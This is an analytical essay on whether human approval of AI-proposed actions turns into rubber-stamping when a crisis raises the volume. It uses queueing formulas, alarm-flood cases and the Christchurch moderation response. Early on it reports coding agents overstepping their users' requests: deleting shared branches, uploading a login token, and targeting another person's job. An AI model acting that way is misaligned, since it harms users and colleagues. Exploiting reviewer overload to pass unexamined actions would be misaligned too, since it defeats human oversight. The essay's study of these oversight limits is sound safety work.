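# Human review of AI decisions when a crisis multiplies their number

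## Human sign-off and the argument that a crisis defeats it

Human sign-off is a safeguard for artificial intelligence (AI) systems that can act in the world. The system proposes an action, which takes effect only if a person approves it. Developers build this step into coding assistants, and regulators ask for some form of human control where an AI system could do serious harm. The safeguard works only if the person examines each proposal and would refuse a bad one. Critics argue that a crisis multiplies the proposals and shortens the time for each, so reviewers end up approving actions they have not examined when a mistake would do the most damage.

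Coding agents, which write and run software on a user's behalf, offer a simple example of human sign-off. In its manual mode, Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, asks the user for permission before it runs a command or modifies a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes some of the mistakes that a reviewer would need to stop. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of a project's code) from a shared server. Another uploaded an engineer's login token to a computing cluster. When a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", it looked for the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to somebody else. These agents went further than their users had asked, though none was attacking anyone, and a reviewer has to notice that overreach from the text of a command.

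*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) formally describes the procedure for agents that learn to play video games. At each step, a person sees the current state *s* of the game and the action *a* that the agent proposes. The person lets *a* through unless it would be catastrophic, in which case they block it and send a safe action *a\** to the game instead.

### Sign-off, supervision and audit

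Sign-off is one of several ways to give a person control over an AI system, and these differ in what happens when the person does nothing. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare a required approval to a gate, because the process produces no decision without the person's contribution. When a person instead supervises a running system, the system acts by default, and the supervisor can stop it or change its course. The two arrangements can look almost identical on a screen. A standard scale of automation puts a computer that acts "if the human approves" at level five and a computer that gives the human a limited time to veto at level six, but if the reviewer is absent, only the level-six computer acts.

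An audit comes later still, when the auditor reads logs or samples of past decisions and can correct only the system's future behaviour. If an organisation holds decisions back until somebody has reviewed the batch, Baum and Laux count the review as live supervision with a delay, because it can still stop an individual decision. They also recognise control in advance, in which people set limits on what the system may do and revise them as they learn how it behaves.

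Much of the literature instead distinguishes between a human in the loop, who approves each decision; on the loop, who monitors and steps in on exceptions; and over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates control in the loop as the strongest and the slowest, and warns that it turns into rubber-stamping when the volume grows. Review over the loop can handle the volume, but reviewers discover harm to individuals late. An organisation can use several forms together. In a hospital example from *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient, a system designer watches for a gradual decline in accuracy, and a compliance officer can order retraining. The crisis argument concerns sign-off on individual decisions. Even if it succeeds, the forms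 of review that act later may still limit the damage, provided that somebody can undo it.

Baum and Laux argue that a person who has to click "approve" for every decision, and does so without judgment, oversees nothing. This conclusion is awkward for many official guidelines. They reserve the term "human oversight" for people who are prepared to monitor a system and able to intervene in it, and they think a well-staffed team ready to intervene may protect better than perfunctory approval of every decision.

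### What makes a review real

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) set four conditions for a real review. The reviewer must have usable evidence, enough time to weigh it, the authority to refuse, and a workable way to enforce the refusal. Without these conditions, they write, approval becomes "largely formal".

These conditions can fail separately. A reviewer lacks evidence when the approval prompt leaves out what matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about AI agents and users' files, and traces 31 of them in part to uninformative approval prompts, which showed a command but not its effect. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but the user who agrees to it authorises whatever code the script contains. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot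 catch an error in the details of a later step. Reviewers can also lack time; Saunders and colleagues had to slow their games down so that the human could keep up. Authority and means are missing when reviewers have what Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or objections that the workplace routinely ignores.

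Sterz and colleagues argue that an effective overseer has causal power over the system, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions. Power and knowledge roughly cover the four conditions of evidence, time, authority and a working button. Self-control and intentions matter too, because a reviewer can meet all four conditions and still not look. In their example, a person oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that anyone's mind would wander. A reviewer whose employer rewards speed may not want to look. The four conditions therefore make a real review possible but don't guarantee one.

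Rubber-stamping means approving without an examination that could have led to a refusal. It can happen because one of the four conditions is missing, or because all four are present and the reviewer does not make use of them. One cause of the second failure is automation bias, in which people treat a machine's output as a substitute for looking into the matter themselves and so accept its advice without enough checking. Automation bias differs from approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention after too many prompts, because it can affect even the first proposal on a quiet day. The evidence for both should be read with some caution, because most experiments had people review a machine's suggestions. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), researchers have rarely tested whether the findings carry over to actions that a system takes on its own, although many assume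 that they do.

Two cases put the definition under strain. Take first a reviewer who approves 99% of proposals because 99% are sound. Let *p* be the share of proposals that are harmful, *c* the catch rate (the share of harmful proposals that the reviewer stops) and *f* the share of sound proposals that the reviewer refuses by mistake. Then

approval rate = 1 − [*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*].

Suppose that 10 proposals in 1,000 are harmful. A careful reviewer refuses those ten and nothing else, so *c* = 1, *f* = 0, and the approval rate is 99%. A second reviewer, who reads nothing and refuses ten proposals at random, also approves 99% but stops on average only a tenth of one harmful proposal, a catch rate of 1%. A third, who refuses ten sound proposals and approves every harmful one, has the same approval rate. The careful reviewer is not rubber-stamping, since each examination could have ended in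 a refusal, but the approval rate does not distinguish this reviewer from the other two. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Careful review of mostly harmless commands could produce the same rate, but in a separate experiment testers stopped only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands.

The other case is a reviewer who reads every proposal closely and spots every error but cannot refuse, perhaps because a superior reverses each refusal. By the definition this too is rubber-stamping, however diligent the reviewer, because the approval stops no errors and the catch rate is zero. Gaube and colleagues list what people need in order to notice a problem (the right information, the ability to pick out the relevant signs, and a correct reading of them) separately from what they need in order to intervene. Their conditions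 for intervening include its downsides. A reviewer who may refuse in principle, but who faces a reprimand for the delay or has no alternative to offer, is only partly able to refuse, and a crisis tends to reduce that ability further.

So one should ask for the catch rate, and also for how many sound proposals the reviewer blocks, because a reviewer who refuses everything has a perfect catch rate and is useless. The catch rate is harder to obtain than an approval rate, which needs only a log of clicks. Somebody has to establish which proposals were harmful, either by investigating afterwards or by planting known errors among the real proposals.

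### Where the argument comes from

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described much of the problem for process plants and aircraft. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. The operator's skills meanwhile decline for lack of practice. Something has usually already gone wrong when the operator takes over, so the operator ought to be "more rather than less skilled, and less rather than more loaded, than average", but automation tends to produce the opposite. An operator who has to act quickly can do so only on minimum information, because a picture of the plant's condition takes time to build up. Bainbridge considered even ordinary monitoring an "impossible task" where the computer decides faster than the person and takes more into account, because the person cannot check in real time that it is following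 its rules.

The operators in Bainbridge's 1983 paper could take over from an automated system, and on most days their difficulty was that too little happened. Reviewers who must approve decisions before they take effect may instead be busy all day. The crisis argument draws on the paper's account of the moment of take-over, when the demands on a person jump just as the person is poorly placed to meet them.

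AI researchers described a similar difficulty in training AI systems. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei and colleagues (2016) gave the name "scalable oversight" to the problem of supervising a system when people have too little time to evaluate everything it does. A cleaning robot, for instance, might have to learn from easily observed signals such as visible dirt, because nobody can inspect the office in detail after every attempt. Without assuming a crisis, they also identified two obstacles to having a person check an agent's potentially unsafe actions. There may be too many actions for human oversight to be practical, or they may happen too fast for people to judge.

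Saunders and colleagues tested the idea a year later. A person watched every frame of play for about four and a half hours and blocked catastrophic actions, after which a classifier trained on the person's decisions took over. The agents caused no catastrophes in Pong and Space Invaders, where the catastrophes were chosen to be easy to recognise. In Road Runner, where they were more varied, the scheme cut deaths per frame from 0.005 to 0.0001 but did not eliminate them. They estimated that other Atari games would need years of human time. That estimate is discouraging about the labour involved. The results are more encouraging about whether people can stay attentive, though a few hours of a slowed-down game are an easy test. Research on scalable oversight has since concentrated on supervising systems that may outperform people, and has paid less attention to the quantity of output. *Comprehension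 Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no known literature on extending *human* oversight to large volumes of AI output.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, applied Bainbridge's irony to AI agents. Someone using an agent to reach a goal is also supposed to oversee it, judging plans, commands and explanations that arrive faster than anyone can read them. Repeated use wears down the judgment and expertise this requires, so that, in their phrase, "oversight degrades the overseer". They also argue that if developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them, tired reviewers will teach the system to produce whatever is easiest to approve, such as confident summaries that are quick to skim.

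One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise an action in the middle of a plan that is already running. They seem right that the second task is harder, but this does not establish how much people can learn. Theirs is a position paper, and some of its evidence of mental decline comes from self-reports and from people who wrote essays with a language model, which is a different task from reviewing proposals. The paper also describes a slow decline over months of use, whereas a crisis affects reviewers within hours. If both effects are real, they compound, because the reviewer who faces an emergency has already lost some of the skill needed to deal with it.

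### The argument and what would refute it

Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

1. A crisis raises the number of actions that AI systems propose.
2. A crisis cuts the time available for each proposal.
3. Review capacity, the number of proposals a team can examine properly in a given time, cannot rise as fast.
4. Overloaded reviewers approve proposals rather than refuse them or let them wait.

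Therefore sign-off becomes nominal in a crisis, when errors cost most.

The argument needs only one of premises 1 and 2, because either more proposals or less time could overload a team. It needs both premise 3 and premise 4. If capacity keeps pace, there is no overload, and if overloaded reviewers refuse or wait, the crisis produces delay, which may be very harmful but leaves the safeguard in place. The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that errors do more harm in a crisis than on an ordinary day. This is plausible for irreversible actions but less so for the routine paperwork that an emergency also generates.

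One could test premise 1 by comparing records of how many proposals reached reviewers before and during a range of crises. Flat or falling numbers would refute it. A rise made up of near-identical proposals would weaken it, because one decision might settle many of them. For ordinary work, Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend that the agent finish a logical unit and present the whole batch for review.

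Premise 2 combines two claims. The first is simple arithmetic, since reviewers have less time for each proposal if proposals multiply and their hours do not. The second, independent claim is that events impose their own deadlines. Evidence that most proposals in a crisis could wait some hours without added harm would refute it. Bainbridge distinguishes failures in which a process can safely run on for several minutes, which gives an operator time to work out what is happening, from failures within seconds, for which only an automatic response is fast enough. A single emergency probably contains proposals of both kinds, so the premise may well hold for some and not others.

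To refute premise 3, an organisation would have to show that it raised its review capacity as fast as proposals arrived and still caught the same share of errors. High output alone would not show this. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a report that an agent system at the payments company Stripe produces more than 1,300 proposed code changes a week, all subject to human review, but notes that this figure does not show how thorough the review is or whether it changed any verdict. Extra staff would help only after they had learned the situation. The plant operators Bainbridge described arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Better tools might raise capacity sooner. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests search, clustering and summaries of what the agents have done, and an experiment could measure whether reviewers who rely on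 summaries still catch the errors.

The clearest refutation of Premise 4, which is a claim about behaviour, would be a catch rate that holds steady as the load grows while refusals or the backlog increase. Organisations can also take the choice away from reviewers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes a maximum load for each reviewer, beyond which the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more people. If managers kept to such a rule in an emergency, reviewers would rarely be overloaded, and their habits under overload would matter little.

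The evidence for premise 4 is easy to overrate. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their line-by-line comments fell by 22%, while approvals of human-written code in the same projects went down. The approval rate rose with experience rather than with calendar time, which counts against the explanation that the agents simply got better. But the delay before a review also grew to about three and a half times its earlier length, so some of the load led to longer waits, which the premise says should not happen. These figures also don't count the faulty changes that got through, and only that count would distinguish reviewers who had stopped looking from reviewers who had learned which changes were safe to pass quickly.

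## The arithmetic of review capacity

Whether a growing load leads to longer waits or careless approvals depends first on how much the reviewers can examine. Suppose ten reviewers share one queue of proposals and need an average of five minutes for each. Each reviewer can examine 12 proposals an hour, so the team's review capacity is 120 an hour, provided five minutes is enough for a proper examination. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) states this limit in terms of time, requiring that the number of items multiplied by the reviewer time each one needs not exceed the reviewer time available. Ten reviewers have 600 minutes in an hour, and 120 proposals at five minutes each use all of them.

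### Utilisation and waiting times

Let *λ* be the arrival rate, *μ* the number of proposals one reviewer can examine in an hour, and *N* the number of reviewers. Utilisation is the arrival rate divided by the review capacity:

*ρ* = *λ* / (*Nμ*).

At 80 arrivals an hour, the team's utilisation is 80/120, or 67%. Some proposals still have to wait, even though a third of the reviewers' time over the day goes unused. Proposals arrive irregularly and some take longer to review than others, so all ten reviewers are occasionally busy at once.

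The Erlang-C formula, which dates from the early telephone exchanges, gives the probability *P* that a new proposal finds every reviewer busy. Write *A* = *λ*/*μ* for the average number of reviewers at work, *N*! for the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *N*, and

*X* = (*A*ᴺ / *N*!) × *N* / (*N* − *A*).

Then

*P* = *X* / (1 + *A* + *A*²/2! + … + *A*ᴺ⁻¹/(*N* − 1)! + *X*).

The terms before *X* in the denominator are the relative chances of finding no reviewer busy, one busy, two busy and so on up to *N* − 1, while *X* covers every situation in which all *N* are busy. The average wait before a review begins is

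*W* = *P* / (*Nμ* − *λ*),

which the textbook *Introduction to Queueing Theory and Stochastic Teletraffic Models* (2013) describes as the probability that everyone is busy divided by the spare capacity.

At 108 arrivals an hour, *A* is 9. *X* comes to about 9,609 and the other terms in the denominator to about 4,760, so *P* is 9,609/14,369, or 67%. The spare capacity is 12 proposals an hour, and 0.67/12 of an hour is 3.3 minutes. The same calculation for three arrival rates gives:

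| Arrivals an hour | Utilisation | Chance of having to wait | Average wait | Average number waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 67% | 17% | 16 seconds | 0.3 |
| 108 | 90% | 67% | 3.3 minutes | 6 |
| 118 | 98% | 94% | 28 minutes | 55 |

When arrivals rise from 80 to 108 an hour, the load grows by about a third and the wait becomes 13 times as long. Another ten arrivals an hour multiply the wait by more than eight. In *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation*, Xiao (2026) plots the chance of waiting for teams of 6, 10 and 15 doctors. In each case, delays are modest below about 80% utilisation and rise steeply above it. Larger teams do better at any given utilisation because somebody is more likely to be free. At 90% utilisation, proposals wait an average of 45 minutes for a lone reviewer and 3.3 minutes for the team of ten.

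A team working near capacity is also sensitive to small changes in review time or staffing. If arrivals stay at 108 an hour but the proposals are unfamiliar and take five and a half minutes each instead of five, capacity drops to 109 an hour and the average wait rises from about 3 minutes to 53. If instead one of the ten reviewers falls ill, the other nine can examine exactly 108 an hour, so utilisation is 100% and the queue never reaches a steady length.

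The rule for which actions need approval partly determines the arrival rate. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) applies Erlang-C to actions that AI agents escalate to people, and concludes that nobody can sensibly choose an escalation rule without knowing the number of reviewers. A stricter rule that sent our team 108 proposals an hour instead of 80 would multiply the wait by 13 for what looks like a modest gain in safety, and a review helps little once the action can no longer be undone.

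Spare capacity looks like waste on an ordinary day, and steady growth in the load can use it up without any crisis. Naito calculates that if the load grows by 30% a year, doubling the team once postpones overload by only 2.6 years. At that rate, ten reviewers who now receive 80 proposals an hour would be fully occupied in about a year and a half. The 30% is an illustration, not a forecast, but after such growth the same ten reviewers would have much less slack to absorb a surge than they have today.

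### When arrivals exceed capacity

If arrivals jump to 600 an hour, utilisation rises to 500%, and Erlang-C no longer gives an answer because the average wait keeps growing for as long as the surge lasts. *AI Space Physics* (2026) gives a simple formula that still works. The backlog of AI actions awaiting review at each step is the previous backlog plus new arrivals minus what reviewers can handle, and never less than zero. Our team examines 120 proposals an hour, so its backlog grows by 480 an hour.

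If the reviewers take proposals in order, one that arrives an hour into the surge has 480 ahead of it and waits four hours. After three hours the backlog is 1,440 and a new proposal waits twelve hours. The backlog also outlasts the surge. When arrivals fall back to 80 an hour, the team can review only 40 extra proposals an hour, and clearing 1,440 takes 36 hours of round-the-clock work.

To keep pace with 600 arrivals, ten reviewers would have to finish each proposal in one minute. To keep the five minutes, the organisation would need more than 50 reviewers, since exactly 50 would be at 100% utilisation. With 51, the average wait would be about four minutes. Xiao cites a standard result that the spare capacity a large team needs grows only with the square root of its load. In a surge, it is therefore much harder to find 41 more people who can do the work than to find the few beyond that who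 would keep the queue short.

Without those people, an overloaded team has four outlets. Proposals can wait, somebody can refuse them unread, they can go through unreviewed, or reviewers can spend less time on each. There is no fifth, because the arrivals in any hour must equal

proposals examined + refused unread + let through unread + added to the backlog,

and a team of fixed size can examine more of them only by examining each one faster.

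Naito mentions two of these outlets, writing that once load exceeds capacity, some outputs go unreviewed or each gets a less thorough review. Wang and Rachev prove a related result in *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) for a system that handles low-risk tasks alone and sends the rest to people. Their reviewers work at a fixed speed, so they cannot speed up to meet demand. If the tasks that safety requires a person to see arrive faster than people can handle them, either the queue grows without limit or some of those tasks go through automatically, in breach of the safety limit. A better rule for choosing tasks cannot prevent this; only adding reviewers or turning tasks away at the source can. With 600 arrivals an hour, ten reviewers can keep up only if fewer than a fifth of the proposals require a person.

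That share can change. Wang and Rachev focus mainly on systems that become less reliable when conditions change, so that people must review cases the machine used to handle safely. Suppose 600 proposals arrive each hour and the share needing review rises from 10% to 30% because the AI is operating in unfamiliar conditions. The reviewers' load rises from 60 an hour, half of what they can manage, to 180, so they are overloaded even though the number of proposals hasn't changed.

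The choice of outlet decides what happens to harmful proposals. Suppose that 1% of the 600 are harmful, that a five-minute review catches 90% of those, and that reviewers never refuse a sound proposal by mistake. One also needs a figure for the hurried review. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, assume that each extra minute of review removes the same fraction of the errors still remaining. On that curve a reviewer who catches 90% in five minutes catches 37% in one. In one hour of the surge:

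| What the team does | Harmful actions that take effect | Sound proposals held up |
|---|---|---|
| Examines 120 and lets 480 wait | 0.1 | 475 delayed |
| Examines 120 and refuses 480 unread | 0.1 | 475 refused |
| Examines 120 and lets 480 through unread | 4.9 | none |
| Examines all 600 for one minute each | 3.8 | none |
| Approves all 600 without examination | 6.0 | none |

Waiting and refusing both keep the safeguard intact, but they delay or block sound proposals, which in an emergency may include the urgent ones. On these numbers, reviewing every proposal hurriedly stops about twice as many harmful actions as reviewing a random fifth carefully. That result depends entirely on the assumed curve, which Bartolucci and Vivo recommend that organisations check against their own logs. If a reviewer needs the first minute to work out what a proposal would do, a one-minute review catches nothing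 and belongs in the bottom row.

Rubber-stamping is the extreme case of faster review. As the time spent on each proposal approaches zero, the number a team can process grows without limit and the catch rate falls to zero. Rubber-stamping therefore clears any queue, and a manager who watches only waiting times and backlogs would think the team was coping well.

Premise 4 of the crisis argument, that overloaded reviewers approve proposals rather than refuse them or let them wait, does not follow from this arithmetic. A surge that exceeds capacity forces a team into at least one of the four outlets, but the arithmetic does not determine which. That depends on people's habits, their instructions and what they stand to lose. In Xiao's model of online medical consultation, for example, a doctor can confirm the AI's advice in five minutes and be right 90% of the time, or diagnose independently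 in ten minutes and be right 95% of the time. At 50 patients an hour, the quick method needs at least five doctors and produces five wrong diagnoses an hour, while the slow one needs at least nine and produces two and a half. The doctors' choice of method does not depend on the length of the queue. They use the quick method if they bear no more than 60% of the loss from an error, and diagnose independently if they bear more. Xiao assumed these accuracies and costs, so the model is not evidence of what real doctors do. It does show that reviewers with the same load can work carefully or hastily, so settling premise 4 requires evidence about how people behave.

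### Bursts, uneven reviews and returning errors

The first table probably understates the waits in a real crisis. Erlang-C holds when proposals arrive independently at a steady average rate and review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. In an emergency, one event may set off many proposals at once, and difficult cases may take much longer than routine ones.

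For uneven review times, Bartolucci and Vivo use the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula. It applies to a single reviewer, or to a team that one can treat as a single reviewer:

*W* = *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) × (1 + *v*)/2 × *S*.

Here *S* is the average review time and *v* measures how uneven review times are (their variance divided by *S*²). The first factor is congestion, which grows without limit as utilisation approaches 100%. The second factor multiplies it.

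A lone reviewer at 90% utilisation might average five minutes per review. If every review takes exactly five minutes, *v* is 0 and proposals wait 22.5 minutes on average. With the spread that Erlang-C assumes, *v* is 1 and the average wait is 45 minutes. If nine proposals in ten are routine and take one minute, while the tenth takes 41, the average review time and utilisation are unchanged, but *v* is 5.76 and the average wait is about two and a half hours, because everything that arrives during a long review queues behind it. An organisation that records only the average review time can't tell these three cases apart.

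Bursts of arrivals also lengthen waits. An approximation by the mathematician John Kingman replaces the 1 in the second factor with a measure of how irregular the gaps between arrivals are, which equals 1 for independent arrivals and is higher when they cluster. If this measure is 4, the lone reviewer's 45-minute wait becomes nearly two hours. The approximation is most accurate when reviewers are busy almost all the time, as they are likely to be in a crisis.

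When 80 proposals an hour arrive independently at the team of ten, they wait 16 seconds on average. If the same 80 arrive together on the hour and each needs exactly five minutes, the reviewers work through them in eight rounds. The average wait is then 17.5 minutes and the last group waits 35 minutes, although utilisation is 67% in both cases. A surge that lasts a few minutes may therefore not show up in an hourly average. Bursts and uneven review times make waits much longer even in a stable queue, but they do not change the point at which it becomes unstable, which depends only on averages.

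Errors that get past a reviewer add to the load as well. Bartolucci and Vivo count the human time for an AI-assisted task as the review plus any later repair. If *r* is the review time, *m* the share of tasks that come back because an error escaped, and *R* the average time to repair one, the average human time for each task is

*r* + *mR*.

Suppose that 2% of proposals come back to our ten reviewers and that each takes 50 minutes to fix. The average time per proposal rises from five minutes to six, and capacity falls from 120 to 100 an hour. With 108 proposals arriving an hour, a team that believed it was at 90% utilisation is at 108%, and its backlog is growing.

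Reviewing faster therefore gains less than it seems to, because hurried reviewers let through more errors that have to be repaired later. In a crisis, the length of that delay matters. Errors found within the hour compete with new proposals for attention. If they are found a month later, haste has moved work out of the emergency, though the damage may have grown in the meantime.

Errors that return for repair also make task times more uneven. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's numerical examples, a task takes an hour by hand. With AI, it takes half an hour to review, and 15% of tasks return for repairs that average two hours and twenty minutes, so the average human time falls to 51 minutes. But if the team would be at 50% utilisation working by hand, their formula gives an average wait of 42 minutes with AI and 33 without, because a few long repairs hold up everything behind them. At 90% utilisation,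 AI cuts the average wait from about five hours to about three. AI shortens the wait above about 76% utilisation, since a small saving in average time helps more as a team nears overload.

### When AI relieves an overloaded team

A serious objection to the crisis argument, which assumes that AI creates the workload, is that in many emergencies the tasks would exist anyway. A flood produces insurance claims whether or not an AI system drafts the decisions, and a team that handled them all by hand might be overwhelmed sooner.

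Bartolucci and Vivo give the condition under which AI helps. If a task takes *h* minutes by hand, then AI reduces the load only if

*r* + *mR* < *h*.

Review and expected repairs together must take less human time than doing the task without AI. How fast the AI produces its draft does not matter. If the team is already overloaded by hand, a large enough share of the tasks must also go through AI. With *T* for the minutes of human time available in an hour, that share has to be greater than

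(*λh* − *T*) / (*λ*(*h* − *r* − *mR*)).

The numerator is the excess work that arrives each hour, and the denominator is the time AI would save if it handled every task.

Suppose that our ten people handle claims, that a claim takes ten minutes by hand, and that 80 arrive in an hour. The team needs 800 minutes to handle them but has only 600, so the backlog grows. With AI, a claim takes an average of six minutes, with five for review and, as before, an average of one for later repairs. This saves four minutes per claim, or 320 minutes if all 80 go through AI. The team must save more than 200 minutes to keep the queue stable, so more than 62.5% of the claims must go through AI. At 70%, the team's utilisation is 96%, and the queue is stable but slow. At 100%, utilisation is 80%, and the team has time to spare while still giving each claim a five-minute review.

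This objection answers the crisis argument only for moderate surges. If 110 claims arrive in an hour, the team is overloaded even with full use of AI, because at six minutes per claim it can handle only 100. At 600 an hour, the average human time per claim, including repairs, would have to be under one minute. The objection is also weaker where AI adds to the number of tasks. Bartolucci and Vivo hold the arrival rate fixed but acknowledge that AI may make requests easier to submit and bring in more marginal cases. If AI raised the 80 claims to more than 100, the gain would be lost. Coding agents may have no fixed stock of tasks, because many of the commands awaiting approval exist only because an agent proposed them.

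A team can also meet the condition on paper by reviewing badly. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that AI will look artificially cheap if customers, auditors or other departments deal with the errors that escape. Suppose that a fifth of the AI's drafts contain an error and that reviewers catch 90% of those in five minutes, leaving the 2% that come back. On the curve used earlier, a one-minute review would let about 12.6% come back. Repairs at 50 minutes each would raise the average human time to 7.3 minutes a claim, more than with five-minute reviews. But if the claimants had to sort out the errors themselves, the team would record only one minute a claim and a capacity of 600 an hour.

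## Why crises bring more decisions and less time for each

The calculations above assumed a jump from 80 proposals an hour to 600. According to premises 1 and 2 of the crisis argument, real crises also raise the number of actions that AI systems propose, and they cut the time available for each. Refineries, social media companies, armies and software maintainers have all had emergencies in which people had to judge a machine's output. Most of these machines were not AI agents waiting for approval, so some cases fit the argument more loosely than others.

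### What multiplies the proposals

Let *E* be the number of events an hour that an AI system handles, *k* the average number of proposals it makes for each event, and *s* the share of proposals it escalates to a person. The arrival rate is then

*λ* = *E* × *k* × *s*.

Suppose that on an ordinary day a system handles 40 events an hour, makes 10 proposals for each and escalates a fifth of them, so its reviewers receive 80 proposals an hour. If an emergency doubles the events, raises the proposals per event to 15 and increases the escalated share to a half, the reviewers receive 600 an hour. That is 7.5 times as many, even though no single change is dramatic.

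*E* rises when more things go wrong, as when a storm produces more insurance claims. It also rises when managers give the AI new tasks because the people who used to do them are ill, busy or overwhelmed. Delegating these tasks is also risky because people have little time in an emergency to test the AI on them first.

*k* rises when one fault sets off many alerts. A failed pump changes pressures, levels and temperatures further down the line, and each change may trip its own alarm. One decision could settle many of these alerts, but somebody first has to recognise that they share a cause. *k* also rises because AI agents can generate proposals with almost no effort. A junior employee who has to write up each request will not submit twenty versions, but an AI agent easily can. Critics of AI-assisted target selection in Gaza and Iran make a similar complaint.

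If the system acts alone when it is confident and escalates when it is not, *s* rises in unfamiliar conditions. In Wang and Rachev's model, this rise alone can overload a team. But a system may also stay confident in conditions it has never met. Reviewers would then see no surge, and Premise 1 would be false, but the system's errors would take effect without anyone signing off on them.

### What shortens the time

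Reviewers run short of time when colleagues are ill or busy with the emergency, or when cases need more context than usual. As the queueing figures showed, when a team is near capacity, one absence or an extra half-minute per review makes waits much longer, even if no more proposals arrive.

Events may also set a deadline, regardless of staffing. Some deadlines are physical, such as the time before a tank overflows. Others depend on an adversary, who can learn how long a review takes and act sooner. Extra reviewers add working time but can't extend a deadline. If a missile will land in a minute, fifty idle reviewers still have only a minute to decide. Premise 3, about how fast capacity can rise, therefore matters much less when the deadline is very short.

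### Alarm floods in industrial plants

On 24 July 1994, lightning started a fire at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales and disturbed several units. Operators kept one, the catalytic cracker, running. The control system showed a valve as open when it was shut, so liquid kept flowing into a vessel and could not drain out. About five hours after the first disturbance, some 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, found that two operators had faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion. That is one alarm every 2.4 seconds, or about 12.5 a minute for each operator.

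Process engineers have since agreed on limits. The best-known guidance is EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), now in its fourth edition, from an association of companies that run industrial plants. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) brings its limits together with those of two technical standards:

| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms per operator in ten minutes, plant stable | about 1 | more than 2 |
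| Most alarms in any ten minutes, plant upset | 10 or fewer | more than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | under 1% | over 2.5% |

An alarm flood begins when an operator receives more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five. The guidance sets a target of one alarm in ten minutes for steady operation, based on an estimate that an operator needs about that long to evaluate the situation, act, and see the plant respond. Each operator at Milford Haven received alarms at about 125 times the target rate and more than 12 times the rate at which a flood begins.

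An Esso plant had a problem similar to Milford Haven's. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* reports that, after an incident there, investigators counted 8,500 alarms in a single 12-hour shift, or about 12 a minute.

These figures somewhat exaggerate the number of decisions. Many alarms in a flood come from the same disturbance, and some need only a glance. Chemical Engineering, a trade magazine, treats about 300 alarms a day as the most an operator can manage, but adds that over periods as short as ten minutes, the acceptable rate depends on what each alarm requires. An operator responding to an alarm also has to work out an action, whereas one reviewing a proposal only has to judge it. The refinery is therefore a clear example of one fault producing many alerts with a physical deadline, but a looser example of human sign-off.

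In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton varied both the rate of alarms and the proportion that mattered. Target alarms made up 2%, 6% or 10% of the total, and information appeared every one, four or eight seconds. How well people detected the targets depended on the rate but not on the proportion. If this carries over to AI proposals, reviewers may cope with a queue of mostly harmless items as long as it moves slowly. The evidence for this is fairly thin, because participants only had to spot an alarm, not decide what to do about it, and because, as Stanton points out, real plant operators rarely have to acknowledge alarms the moment they appear.

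The process at Milford Haven carried on without needing the operators' approval, and they could not make it wait. An alarm that nobody examined therefore had the same effect as an approval. The IChemE Safety Centre says that when an alarm system is badly designed, operators in an upset commonly notice that something is wrong, abandon the alarms and look for the cause by other means. It adds that alarm systems are most useful during an upset, which is also when most of them fail.

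### Christchurch, 2019

Content moderation is closer to sign-off. Software flags a video as a likely breach of the rules, and the video comes down if a person watches it and agrees. On 15 March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the killing live on Facebook. Users copied the video to other sites. Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief product officer, said in an interview (KETR, *YouTube's Chief Product Officer On How The Company Responded To Mosque Shootings*, 2019) that new copies arrived at about one a second at some points in the first few hours. YouTube removed tens of thousands of them.

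Copying a video takes almost no effort, so a single event produced a flood of near-identical items. In principle, one decision should have been enough for all of them. YouTube's engineers made a digital fingerprint of the original so that software could delete exact copies. But uploaders deliberately varied the copies, which prevented YouTube from treating them as a batch. They added watermarks, changed the size of the clips or turned the people in them into animations, according to The Independent's *New Zealand shooting*, a reprint of a Washington Post account. Detection was also harder because the attack had only just begun and nobody had a reference file for it, whereas Islamic State videos, Mohan explained, often carry logos that software can learn.

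A few hours in, Mohan and other executives suspended human review and let the software remove whatever it flagged. A reporter who had covered the decision told PBS that the company had never done this before. The executives knew the software would also remove legitimate news reports, and left the publishers to appeal. They also switched off the tool for finding recent uploads. After about 24 hours, they felt they had the problem largely under control.

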